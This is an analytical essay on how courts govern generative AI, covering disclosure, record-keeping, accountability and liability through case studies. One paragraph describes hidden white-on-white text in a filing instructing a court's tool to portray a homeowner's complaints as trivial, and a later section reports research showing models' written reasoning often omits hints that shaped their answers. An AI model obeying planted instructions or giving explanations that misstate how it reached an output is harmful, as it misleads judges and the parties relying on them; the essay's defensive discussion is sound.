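Rules for judges are also incomplete without rules for their staff. The false citations that two American federal judges had to withdraw in 2025 came from a clerk and an intern. Yet in a survey by Canadian Lawyer, only three courts reported having rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. Victoria expects judges to give their staff clear directions. This helps, but a clerk who moves between two judges may have to follow two policies.

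A party can influence even an approved tool by hiding instructions in a document. Software can read white text on a white background that a human reader wouldn't see. A builder's lawyer could use such text to tell the tool to describe the homeowner's complaints as trivial. The English guidance warns judges about hidden instructions, and Quebec's guidelines tell judges there to check a document's content, origin and format before giving it to AI. Few judges can find hidden text reliably, so software should remove or flag it before the document reaches the tool.

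### Training and UNESCO's guidelines

According to CEPEJ, judges who work directly with generative AI should be trained in how to write instructions for it, where it tends to fail and when not to use it. They should also learn to avoid the "bubble effect", CEPEJ's term for when a judge is so impressed by the tool that she stops consulting the original judgments and documents. The Council of Europe says a Model Technology Curriculum for Judges followed in June 2026.

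National rules vary in how firmly they commit to training judges. Quebec's courts undertake to ensure that judges are offered regular training, which is meant to make them more careful without encouraging them to adopt AI. The Spanish instruction provides only that judges "may" receive training, although it makes them fully responsible for anything they decide with a tool's help. In England and Wales, judges should understand a tool's basic capabilities and limits before they use it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) also refers them to a guide to Copilot Chat, the Microsoft chatbot available to them.

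Victoria's pilots have produced some of the most practical advice. Niall reported that AI was more valuable for specific tasks and for material the user already knew. It helped people find passages they had read before, but did not replace the reading. The pilots focused on tasks that did not need complete accuracy or whose output was easy to verify, and avoided those that would take a lot of checking. Judges could learn this in an hour, and it would probably be more useful to them than learning how neural networks work.

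In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and educational agency, launched AI guidelines for courts that have no policy of their own. Its programme for judges, which has trained over 36,000 people in 160 countries, helped to shape them. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes 15 principles, with separate recommendations for judicial organisations and for individual judges. It makes sense to address both, because judges cannot follow a rule about approved tools until an organisation has approved some.

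Global guidelines cannot specify who should approve a tool in a particular country. UNESCO emphasises human oversight, but that general principle is compatible with both Quebec's ban on AI-drafted reasons and Rodriguez's practice. A court that adopts the principles still has to name the person who can switch the tool off and tell its judges whether they may use it for drafting.

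## Telling the parties and keeping a record

If the homeowner loses to the builder, what she can contest depends on what she knows about how the judge decided. She would learn almost nothing from a line stating that the court used AI. She would need to know that a tool had summarised her six-page letter, what the summary contained, and whether the judge had also read the original. If she had the summary, she could see within minutes that it left out the loose tiles she mentioned on page five.

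She might not need disclosure if the judgment never mentions the tiles, because she can already appeal on the ground that the judge did not answer her main argument. Disclosure helps her more when the summary's effect is harder to see, for example when it mentions the tiles but omits that she complained in March, and the judge then finds that she complained too late. Disclosure also helps other people, because the same tool may have dropped similar details from their letters.

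### Two positions on disclosure

Under paragraph 61 of the CEPEJ Guidelines, parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling were prepared with the help of generative AI, and courts should document any use of it in judicial decision-making. By contrast, under the English guidance of October 2025, which EIN reproduces, judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, with no exception for AI.

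Brazil's position is closer to England's. Menna Barreto (2026), in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*, concludes that judges there don't have to state in a decision that they used AI, although the resolution governing court AI also contains a duty to inform outside users in clear terms.

From December 2027, anyone who uses a high-risk AI tool to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are using it, under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Article 86 entitles anyone seriously affected by such a decision to a clear explanation of the tool's role.

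There are good arguments for the English rule. Judges have never had to list the textbooks they opened or the notes their clerks wrote. A judge gives the parties reasons for her decision and is responsible for those reasons, whatever helped her write them. Many countries also keep deliberations secret so that judges can test ideas freely. A judge who asks a tool for the best case against her provisional decision reveals that decision in the question. If she expected the parties to read the exchange, she might not ask, and would lose a useful check.

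A notice might also prompt appeals in cases where the tool made no difference. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens. Since so much ordinary software now includes generative AI, a duty to disclose every use would put a notice in nearly every judgment, and readers would soon ignore these notices.

The comparison with clerks and textbooks is weaker than it looks, because the parties can look up a textbook if the judge cites it, and a clerk is unlikely to make the same mistake in 500 cases. Secrecy also makes people suspicious. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) describes how a Mr Elsbury noticed that letters from HMRC, the UK tax authority, were very uniform, and suspected that it was using AI to reject claims for research tax credits. HMRC would neither confirm nor deny this, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters.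 A tribunal ordered it to disclose whether it had used AI, and if so when. HMRC is not a court, but people who receive similar-sounding judgments may well suspect the same thing, whether or not they are right.

Courts also ask parties about their use of AI. CEPEJ recommends procedural rules that oblige parties to disclose their use of generative AI, with sanctions if they don't. A court that enforced such a rule without disclosing its own AI tools would be hard to defend. England's approach is more consistent, since under its guidance lawyers generally don't need to mention AI that they have used responsibly. But the guidance encourages judges to ask people without lawyers whether a chatbot wrote their documents.

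The two positions are easier to combine than they first appear, because "generally" leaves room for exceptions in England and CEPEJ does not specify whether the parties should learn about a tool from the judgment or by asking. CEPEJ's paragraph covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a risk score from a simple points system, which could matter far more to a defendant than the use of generative AI to tidy up a paragraph.

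### What two judges disclosed

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal considered whether HMRC had to hand over more documents in eleven linked tax appeals worth about £15 million. Judge Christopher McNall granted part of the request and wrote near the end of his decision, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

He explained that he had "principally" used it to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The tool was the private version of Copilot Chat that the judiciary provides. He thought the application suited AI because both sides had made their arguments entirely in writing, and he did not have to hear evidence or decide whether anyone was honest. He wrote that he alone had weighed the arguments and decided the terms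 of the order. He cited the rule that judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so in this case.

McNall states what he used AI for and who decided the case, and he lists the five written submissions he considered. Each side could therefore compare his description of its arguments with its own submissions. But he says he used AI "principally" for this task, which leaves open whether he used it for anything else, and he did not publish the summaries or say whether he had corrected them.

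Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. McNall described using AI to summarise documents, not to draft the ruling as the headline states. Someone who read only the headline would be misled, which is a practical reason for a notice to name the task in its first sentence.

Kevin Newsom, a US appeal judge, disclosed much more in the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurer refused to defend him against a claim over a child's injury. The parties argued about whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy. The court ruled against Snell on another ground, which was that he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment in his insurance application. Newsom agreed with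 the result but wrote separately about how he had approached the word "landscaping".

Newsom (2024) recounts that dictionaries had not given him a clear answer on the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning, and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, said it depended on the definition and that there was no right or wrong answer.

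Newsom printed both questions and all the answers in an appendix, and recommended this as a best practice. He pointed out that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, so a published query could be more transparent than the usual method. He also came to see his second question as a mistake, because he thought the models were better suited to showing how people use a word than to applying it to particular facts. He suggested that judges try several wordings and models, and report the range of results.

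This is about as complete as disclosure can be, and it lets readers disagree with Newsom. They can see, for example, that ChatGPT's "yes" was fairly weak and that Bard's answer helped neither side much. But he does not mention showing the answers to the parties before the ruling. Any failure to do so did no harm here because the result did not depend on the answers. If it had, Snell and his insurer would have needed to see them while they could still argue about them.

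### Facts and authorities that neither party has seen

In June 2024 a Dutch judge used ChatGPT's answers in deciding a case, according to van Duin and Rietveld (2025) in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*. A man claimed that his neighbours' roof extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. The judge used ChatGPT's figures for the average lifespan of solar panels and the average price of electricity to help estimate the damages. He also relied on ChatGPT in finding that damaged insulation could not be reused.

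Small differences in such figures can matter. If the shade cost the owner 150 euros a year, a lifespan of 30 years instead of 25 would add 750 euros to the damages. If the court discloses its use of AI only in the judgment, it is too late for either side to produce the manufacturer's data sheet.

This problem would exist even if the chatbot's figures were right. In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where a court had gathered documents itself and relied on them without showing them to the parties. So if a tool supplies a fact that could affect the result and is neither in the file nor common knowledge, the judge needs to invite the parties to comment on it before deciding.

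Some Dutch commentators thought the solar panel ruling acceptable as long as the parties had been able to discuss ChatGPT's figures. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree. ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time, and its output was not an original source that anyone could check. They see little use in asking the parties to comment on it, especially if the parties don't know the version and the prompt. They seem right, because a party can hardly rebut a number without knowing where it came from. The judge should first look for a real source, such as official energy statistics, and send it to both sides with a short deadline for comments. If she can't find one, she should ask the parties for evidence.

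Courts already apply a similar standard to litigants. Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI lists an asylum appeal in which the court gave no weight to ChatGPT output submitted for the claimant because it was unverifiable. It also includes a 2024 ruling in which the high court of Manipur, in India, disclosed using Google and ChatGPT 3.5 for background knowledge. Judges should not rely on chatbot answers that they would reject from a lawyer.

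Legal authorities are slightly different because judges in many countries may apply law that nobody has cited. If a tool finds another case on a rule that both sides have already argued about, the judge can read it and use it, but if the case raises a new point that could decide the dispute, the judge should invite comment. In the builder's claim, a tool might find a precedent under which payment counts as acceptance of the work. Neither side has mentioned acceptance, so the homeowner needs a chance to explain why she paid any deposit.

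### A graded rule, and three uses

How much a court discloses could depend on whether the tool's output might have changed the result and whether the parties could find this out for themselves.

A judge who uses a tool to correct spelling does not need to mention it in the judgment or record it in a log. The court can name the tool on its website. This exemption applies only if the judge accepts corrections one at a time, because software that rewrites whole sentences can change the meaning of a statement such as "she did not accept the work". If the tool rewrites whole sentences, the court should keep the text from before and after the changes.

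A file summary could change the result, so it needs a log entry and a short notice to the parties. Either party should be able to get a copy, which fits CEPEJ's wish for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated outputs. In a contested case, the court would do even better to send the summary to both sides before the judge decides. They know the file well, and the homeowner would probably notice the missing tiles at once. Some parties would quarrel over the wording, so the court should ask them to point out only factual errors and omissions.

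A defendant should receive his risk score before the hearing, together with each factor behind it and the records that supplied the data. He may be the only person who knows that one of the convictions belongs to someone else with his name, and notice in the judgment would come too late for him to say so. The judge should explain in her decision what part the score played and which other reasons support the result. In *Loomis*, the court also required those other reasons, although it allowed the formula to stay secret.

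### A sample log entry and notice

CEPEJ wants full traceability, and refers to an international standard under which organisations log inputs, model decisions, errors and what users did. For the homeowner's letter, an entry could be quite short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | File summariser 2.4, with the court's settings of 1 September 2026 |
| Input | Defendant's letter of 14 September 2026 (document 7, six pages) and the court's standard instruction for summaries |
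| Output | Summary of 160 words, saved unchanged as document 7A |
| Checks | The judge read the whole letter on 2 October and compared it with the summary |
| Changes | The judge added the complaint about loose tiles on page five |

Software should fill in the first three rows. If a judge had to write each whole entry herself, at two minutes each, the entries for a batch of 40 drafts would take her 80 minutes, and she would probably start copying old ones. The last row records what she changed but not why, which is consistent with CEPEJ's rule that judges need not justify departing from a tool.

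The court must save the output itself. Running the same instruction again later may produce a different summary, particularly after an update.

The notice in the judgment could then read:

> The court used an AI tool to summarise the defendant's letter of 14 September 2026. The judge read the whole letter, corrected the summary and decided the case herself. Either party may ask the court for a copy of the summary.

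The second sentence could become standard text that appears whether or not the judge read anything, so the software should insert it only after she has completed the row on checks.

### Who may see the log, and for how long

The parties should be able to see the tool's name and version, the list of documents it received and its output. Both sides should get the same material, subject to the usual limits on confidential parts of the file.

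It is harder to decide whether the parties should see the judge's instructions to the AI tool. An instruction to concentrate on payments might explain why a summary left out the tiles, so withholding it could hide the cause of the error. But a judge's open-ended questions about the merits may reveal her deliberations. The court could solve much of this problem by using standard instructions for routine tasks and publishing them. It could keep free-form exchanges sealed in the log, and an appeal judge could read them if a party gave a specific reason to suspect that they had affected the result.

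Auditors need log entries from many cases, but rarely the names of judges or parties. A ministry should get only totals, so that it cannot use the log to pressure individual judges. The supplier needs to know what went wrong, and the court can usually explain this without sending the case file.

A court should keep the log at least until the time for appealing or reopening the case has passed. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, users of high-risk tools will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for someone who discovers a default judgment a year later, when a bank freezes her account. Keeping the log forever would put privacy at risk, because it may contain medical or family details. The simplest solution is to store the log with the case file and delete both under the same rules, while the supplier deletes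 its own copies much sooner.

Public chatbots make it harder to keep a record. Once a judge turns off the chat history, as the English guidance advises, the chatbot should permanently delete conversations within 30 days. This is sensible for privacy, but a party in the tax tribunal that decided *Evans* has 56 days to seek permission to appeal. Unless the judge saves the exchange elsewhere, the record may disappear before anyone asks for it.

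### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

CEPEJ wants AI systems to disclose "their internal inference process" and recommends using only models whose decision process is visible. A strict reading would rule out today's large language models, because nobody can yet fully trace how the billions of numbers inside one produce a particular sentence. Yet CEPEJ allows these models for summaries and drafts in the same Guidelines.

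If a judge asks the tool why it left out the tiles, it might respond that the complaint was marginal to the dispute. That response is newly generated text, and it may sound reasonable without describing what caused the omission.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. Newer models may do better, but a court would need evidence of that before treating a model's explanation as a record of how the model reached its output.

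Chatbots are also unreliable sources on how their own services work. Under the English guidance, judges should turn off chat history in ChatGPT and Gemini to prevent their conversations from being used for training. After UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) appeared, an expert sent its author a message quoting an answer from Claude, which described this part of the guidance as inaccurate on the grounds that the major chatbots do not train on users' conversations by default. The author felt unable to check this claim without asking another chatbot, but the suppliers' contracts and privacy terms would have been a better place to look.

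A court can explain some tools exactly. For a points-based score such as the PSA, it can list each factor and the points it added, and anyone can redo the sum. With a language model, the court can check a quotation against the page it came from, even without knowing why the model selected it. If the homeowner suspects that the tool ignores complaints in ordinary letters, the court can also test this by entering the same text several times as a letter and several times on the official form, then comparing the summaries.

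## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

The court's log may show that a tool sent the homeowner's defence to the wrong queue, but somebody still has to act on this. She may want to know what happened, have the judgment set aside, see someone disciplined, and get her money back. People often call all of these "accountability", although they have different conditions and different people are usually responsible for them.

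A court doesn't need to find that anyone was careless before it corrects a judgment. If the judge never saw the defendant's defence, the court should reopen the case even if every clerk followed the rules. Discipline, by contrast, should depend on what a particular person did wrong. The law can require compensation with or without fault. The person best able to explain the error may be an engineer at the AI tool's supplier, who has no power to correct the judgment. An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone who cannot make anybody explain it or put it right.

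### Why nobody may seem responsible

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The person at the top may have known nothing about the mistake, and if everyone is equally to blame, nobody has to answer for it. Thompson proposed asking whether each official contributed to the result by something she did or failed to do, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. For example, a clerk who passes on a tool's error because a manager removed the original document from the screen has a fairly good excuse, but the manager does not.

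The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Manufacturers and operators are normally held responsible for what a machine does because they could predict and control it. If the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, they may be unable to do either, and blaming them would then be unfair.

This argument is less convincing for courts. Anyone who buys a language model should know that it will misread some letters, even though nobody can predict which ones. A ministry can therefore be held responsible for using the tool without enough testing, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake. The law can also require someone to pay compensation without first settling who deserves blame.

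The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew, suddenly flying by hand, lost control of the aircraft and received much of the blame.

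In a court, the person who works most directly with an AI tool is usually a clerk or a judge. Under paragraph 56 of CEPEJ's Guidelines, judges keep "ultimate and exclusive responsibility" for every decision, whatever technology they used. This rule is right if it means that nobody else may decide the case, but it would be unfair if it also meant that a judge alone took the blame for a setting in the tool that she had never seen.

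### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company pointed out a series of errors, including misattributed quotations, and Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected version with the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

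Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July in a case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in education. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked him to clarify or correct it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, people who did not appear in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

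The corrections came fairly quickly, but the explanations took about three months and followed letters of 6 October from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file. News From The States notes that Grassley's letter to Wingate was a general inquiry and not a subpoena, so it did not legally compel him to answer.

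Both judges wrote that someone had published an early draft before the usual checks, but neither explained how this happened. This omission is serious because the checks would probably have caught invented quotations, and a draft with errors from any other source could have been published in the same way.

Grassley was not satisfied with the references to junior staff. In a speech published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argued that a lawyer could not excuse a brief full of errors by blaming a paralegal. He has a point, but the intern and the clerk also only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because they chose the tools and could have checked the output. They probably could not control whether the judge reviewed the draft before it became an order. Neals had also told his staff about the ban on generative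 AI but had not put it in writing.

Neals then put his ban in writing and strengthened his review of opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, with printouts of all the cited cases attached. Some other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing AI than by banning it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

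According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the interim guidance for the federal courts makes both the users of AI and those who approve its use accountable for the resulting work. This is better than a rule that holds only the user accountable.

### False case law in Quebec

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Quebec Superior Court appeared to cite case law that does not exist. The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than 120 million dollars. The defendants have appealed and allege that the false authorities include decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that AI produced them, according to National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?*

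An appeal court may not need to know whether a chatbot or a person invented a case, because reasoning that depends on a case that does not exist is defective either way. But the source matters a good deal for discipline or a claim against a supplier, and it may be impossible to establish without a record of how the judge prepared the decision.

The same court dealt with a clearer case in April 2026, when it annulled the arbitrator's award that Blake discusses. The court held that the arbitrator had relied on sources invented by AI and thereby "delegated part of his decision-making power" (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*). It added that an award may stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary part (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

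### An annulled conviction in Argentina

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a sentence that a chatbot had evidently written to the judge: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste." Point IV rejected the defence's challenges to two of the main pieces of evidence, the security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images.

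The appeal court annulled the conviction in October and ordered a new trial, although the defence had not raised the use of AI. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) that nobody could trace the trial judge's reasoning without his instructions to the chatbot. She thought he had probably delegated the decision. Point IV also named people involved in the trial, which suggested that he had entered their details into the chatbot. She acknowledged that the court would never have discovered any of this without the leftover sentence.

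In March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm, and that the use of AI did not prove either. It also held that an appeal court should review the reasons in the judgment and not the tools behind them, because deliberation is secret, and that the judge who signs a judgment answers for all of its content. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence.

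The reversal is sensible in one respect, since a retrial is a drastic remedy for what may have been help with wording. But the defendant has to show that the use of AI harmed him, while the instructions and answers that might show it remain secret. A sealed log that appeal judges could read would have given both courts better evidence than a stray sentence.

The highest court also held that its rules on AI are binding on judges, even though breaking them does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Discipline is therefore the main way to enforce them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*, the court had opened an ethics investigation after the annulment.

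### Immunity in *Phillips v. Parlade*

A litigant who cannot get a wrong decision corrected may sue the judge, but in the United States such suits almost never succeed. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada judge Mari Parlade over rulings in a family case. He alleged that she had relied "wholly" on AI, without any human thought. He argued that the rulings were therefore not judicial acts and fell outside her jurisdiction, which would have removed her immunity.

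A federal court dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the court's test for immunity. The court asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is plainly a normal judicial function. Because the test depends on the kind of act, how the judge produced the ruling makes no difference.

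The court assumed that Phillips's allegation was true, as courts usually do at this stage. It did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports that claim. The court also did not hold that a judge may lawfully delegate a decision to a machine. Volokh, who drew attention to the ruling, stressed that a litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

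If immunity did not cover claims like Phillips's, anyone who lost a case could allege that AI had decided it, and the judge might then have to prove how she had deliberated. Most judges would have to defend themselves against false allegations so that a few litigants could pursue true ones. The result may still look absurd, because immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgment and Phillips alleged that there was none. The better the other routes work, the easier immunity is to defend.

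### Appeal and discipline

The European Convention on Human Rights offers some protection to people who learn of a judgment only after the deadline for appeal. In *Dilipak and Karakaya v. Turkey* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where courts had ruled against two people who had not been properly notified of the proceedings, and had then refused to reopen the case.

CEPEJ also recommends specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions. A useful one would let people ask, free of charge, to reopen a case because a tool got a fact wrong, with a time limit that starts when the person learns of the error.

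The Council of Europe's non-binding 2010 recommendation on judges rules out disciplinary liability for how a judge interprets the law or weighs evidence, except in cases of malice or gross negligence. American federal law similarly lets a chief judge dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a decision. Without such limits, a government could punish judges for rulings it disliked.

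A judge may still face discipline for conduct around the decision, such as uploading a child's medical report to a public chatbot or repeatedly signing drafts without reading them. It is hard to prove that a judge didn't read a draft unless the court records which documents the judge opened. Severe punishment may lead people to hide mistakes. A clerk who reports a faulty tool on the day he notices the fault helps everyone whose case it has affected, so the court should generally not punish him for the files he approved earlier.

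### What the State pays

Under paragraph 76 of the CEPEJ Guidelines, the State should take responsibility for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI. It may not use the system's autonomy or complexity as an excuse to refuse redress. This rule is good for injured people because they would not have to work out whether the judge or the software caused the mistake.

However, CEPEJ wants States to do this "in line with existing principles of governmental liability", and those principles are often restrictive. German law generally makes the State pay for a wrong judgment only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime. In Spain, someone claiming compensation for a judicial error must first get a court to declare the error, but a claim for the abnormal functioning of the justice system does not need this declaration. So a tenant might say that the software malfunctioned, while the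 State replies that the judge made an error of judgment.

European Union law adds little for most people. In *Köbler* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that a State must compensate people when a court of last instance commits a manifest breach of EU law, but a local court hearing an eviction claim is seldom the last instance. In the United States, a judge's immunity can also protect the public body that employs her. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated in an unrelated case that an employer is not liable for an employee's act if the employee is immune from suit.

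Paragraph 76, like CEPEJ's rule on disclosure, covers only generative AI, so a State that adopts the principle should extend it to all court software, including ordinary scanning programs.

### What the supplier pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

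Several of its rules would help someone harmed by a court tool. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect was likely. A supplier cannot reduce its liability by showing that somebody else, such as a judge who failed to check the output, also contributed to the damage.

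The supplier also cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. An opinion piece in National Magazine criticises AI companies for relying on a small notice that their products can make mistakes, which it compares to fine print. Under the Directive, such a notice may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but it cannot by itself remove the supplier's liability.

The Directive's main weakness here is that it covers only some kinds of damage. These are death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. Most harm from a wrong judgment is financial, so a homeowner who wrongly had to pay 1,800 euros would probably get nothing from the supplier under the Directive.

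The Directive may also not cover a tool that a ministry develops for its own courts, because it concerns products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission proposed rules to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew them in 2025. Where the Directive does not apply, an injured person would have to rely on national law, under which she may need to prove that a supplier with which she had no contract was careless towards her.

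### What regulators may inspect

Regulators may be unable to investigate a faulty tool, because the limits on their power over courts acting judicially, which protect independence, can cover more than the judgment itself. In *X and Z v. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), the EU Court of Justice held that a court was acting in its judicial capacity when it gave a journalist access to documents from a case. A court could plausibly argue the same about using software that reads proof of delivery.

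A regulator can investigate the supplier of an AI tool because judicial independence does not protect the company. It may find that the company tested the product badly, but it probably cannot examine how judges used the output in particular cases. The GDPR encourages countries to have a body within the judicial system supervise the use of personal data in judicial work, and Spain's judicial council already does this. Other countries could extend such a body's powers to AI tools, provided it employs people who understand them.

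### A default eviction after a misread proof of service

Suppose a landlord claims 1,900 euros in unpaid rent and asks the court to evict the tenant. A postal worker tries to deliver the claim but cannot find her, and writes this on the delivery certificate. An AI tool misreads the handwriting as "delivered in person". The tenant never learns of the claim, so she files no defence. The court orders her eviction, and a bailiff changes the locks while she is away. The landlord throws away her furniture and lets the flat to someone else.

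Several people contributed to the error. The supplier had tested its recent update to the tool only on printed forms. The ministry installed the update without repeating the court's own test. A court administrator had set a target of 60 files an hour and removed the image of the certificate from the clerk's screen so that the screen would load faster. The clerk approved the delivery, and the judge relied on his approval without opening the certificate.

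| Who | What they should answer for | What would be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Setting the order aside as far as the law allows, and explaining why she accepted that the claim had arrived | Blaming her for the update |
| Clerk | Reporting doubts, and opening the certificate if he had a reason to | Punishing him for not seeing a document that the screen hid |
| Administrator | The target and the missing image | Blaming him for an error rate that nobody had told him about |
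| Ministry | Installing an untested update, and compensating the tenant | Excusing it because a judge signed the order |
| Supplier | Inadequate testing, and helping to find the cause | Making it responsible for the court's target |

On Thompson's two questions, the administrator and the ministry are most to blame within the public sector, because both made choices that contributed to the eviction and neither had much of an excuse. The judge's share of the blame depends on what she could see. If the certificate was one click away, she should have opened it before depriving someone of a home. If the court gave her three minutes for each file, some of the blame shifts to whoever allocated the time.

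Without a plan, the clerk may well be the only person who faces consequences, since his name is beside the approval. A lawsuit would not easily change this. In the United States, he might share the judge's immunity. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said in *Sieber v. District of Columbia* that this immunity covers court staff who carry out integral parts of the judicial function.

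The separate routes cover little of the tenant's loss. Suppose her furniture was worth 900 euros, and she spent 3,100 euros on temporary accommodation and 1,000 euros on moving. Under the new Directive, she could perhaps recover the 900 euros from the supplier if she can show that the defect caused the loss. The other 4,100 euros are purely financial losses, which the Directive does not cover. Setting the order aside clears her name, but she may not get her home back if the new occupant has a valid lease.

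The court then searches for the same misreading and finds 37 other cases. None of these people has appealed.

### One owner for each gap

To prevent each office from waiting for another, the court and the ministry should agree in advance on one owner for each gap.

| Gap | Owner | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the tenant what the software did | The judge who has the power to suspend the tool | Send her a written explanation within 30 days, using the log and the supplier's answers |
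| The other 37 people do not know about the error | The chief clerk | Find and contact them, and send their files to a judge for reopening |
| The most junior person takes the blame | The head of judicial inspection | Examine the settings, targets and approvals before anyone begins disciplinary proceedings |
| The tenant cannot prove who caused her loss | The senior ministry official responsible for court technology | Pay her first, then recover what the supplier owes |
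| An ordinary regulator may not inspect the court's use of the tool | The head of a supervisory body within the judiciary | Audit how judges and clerks used the tool, and publish the findings |

The court should publish the names of these people and replace them promptly when they leave. Each owner needs enough authority and money to do the job. An official who can explain an error but cannot see the supplier's test results would become a new moral crumple zone.

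The ministry should pay first because it chose the tool and can spread the cost, while the tenant needs housing. It can protect itself through its contract with the supplier. If all 38 people lost 5,000 euros each, the losses would total 190,000 euros. If the contract limited the supplier's liability to one year's fees of 80,000 euros, the ministry would bear at least 110,000 euros, so it should negotiate a higher limit that expressly covers financial losses.

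Taxpayers would pay for part of a company's mistake, and some people will object to that, but the alternative is that an evicted tenant pays. The ministry could take the money from its technology budget rather than a general fund for claims. The officials who decide whether to repeat a test before an update would then have less to spend if skipping it led to a claim.
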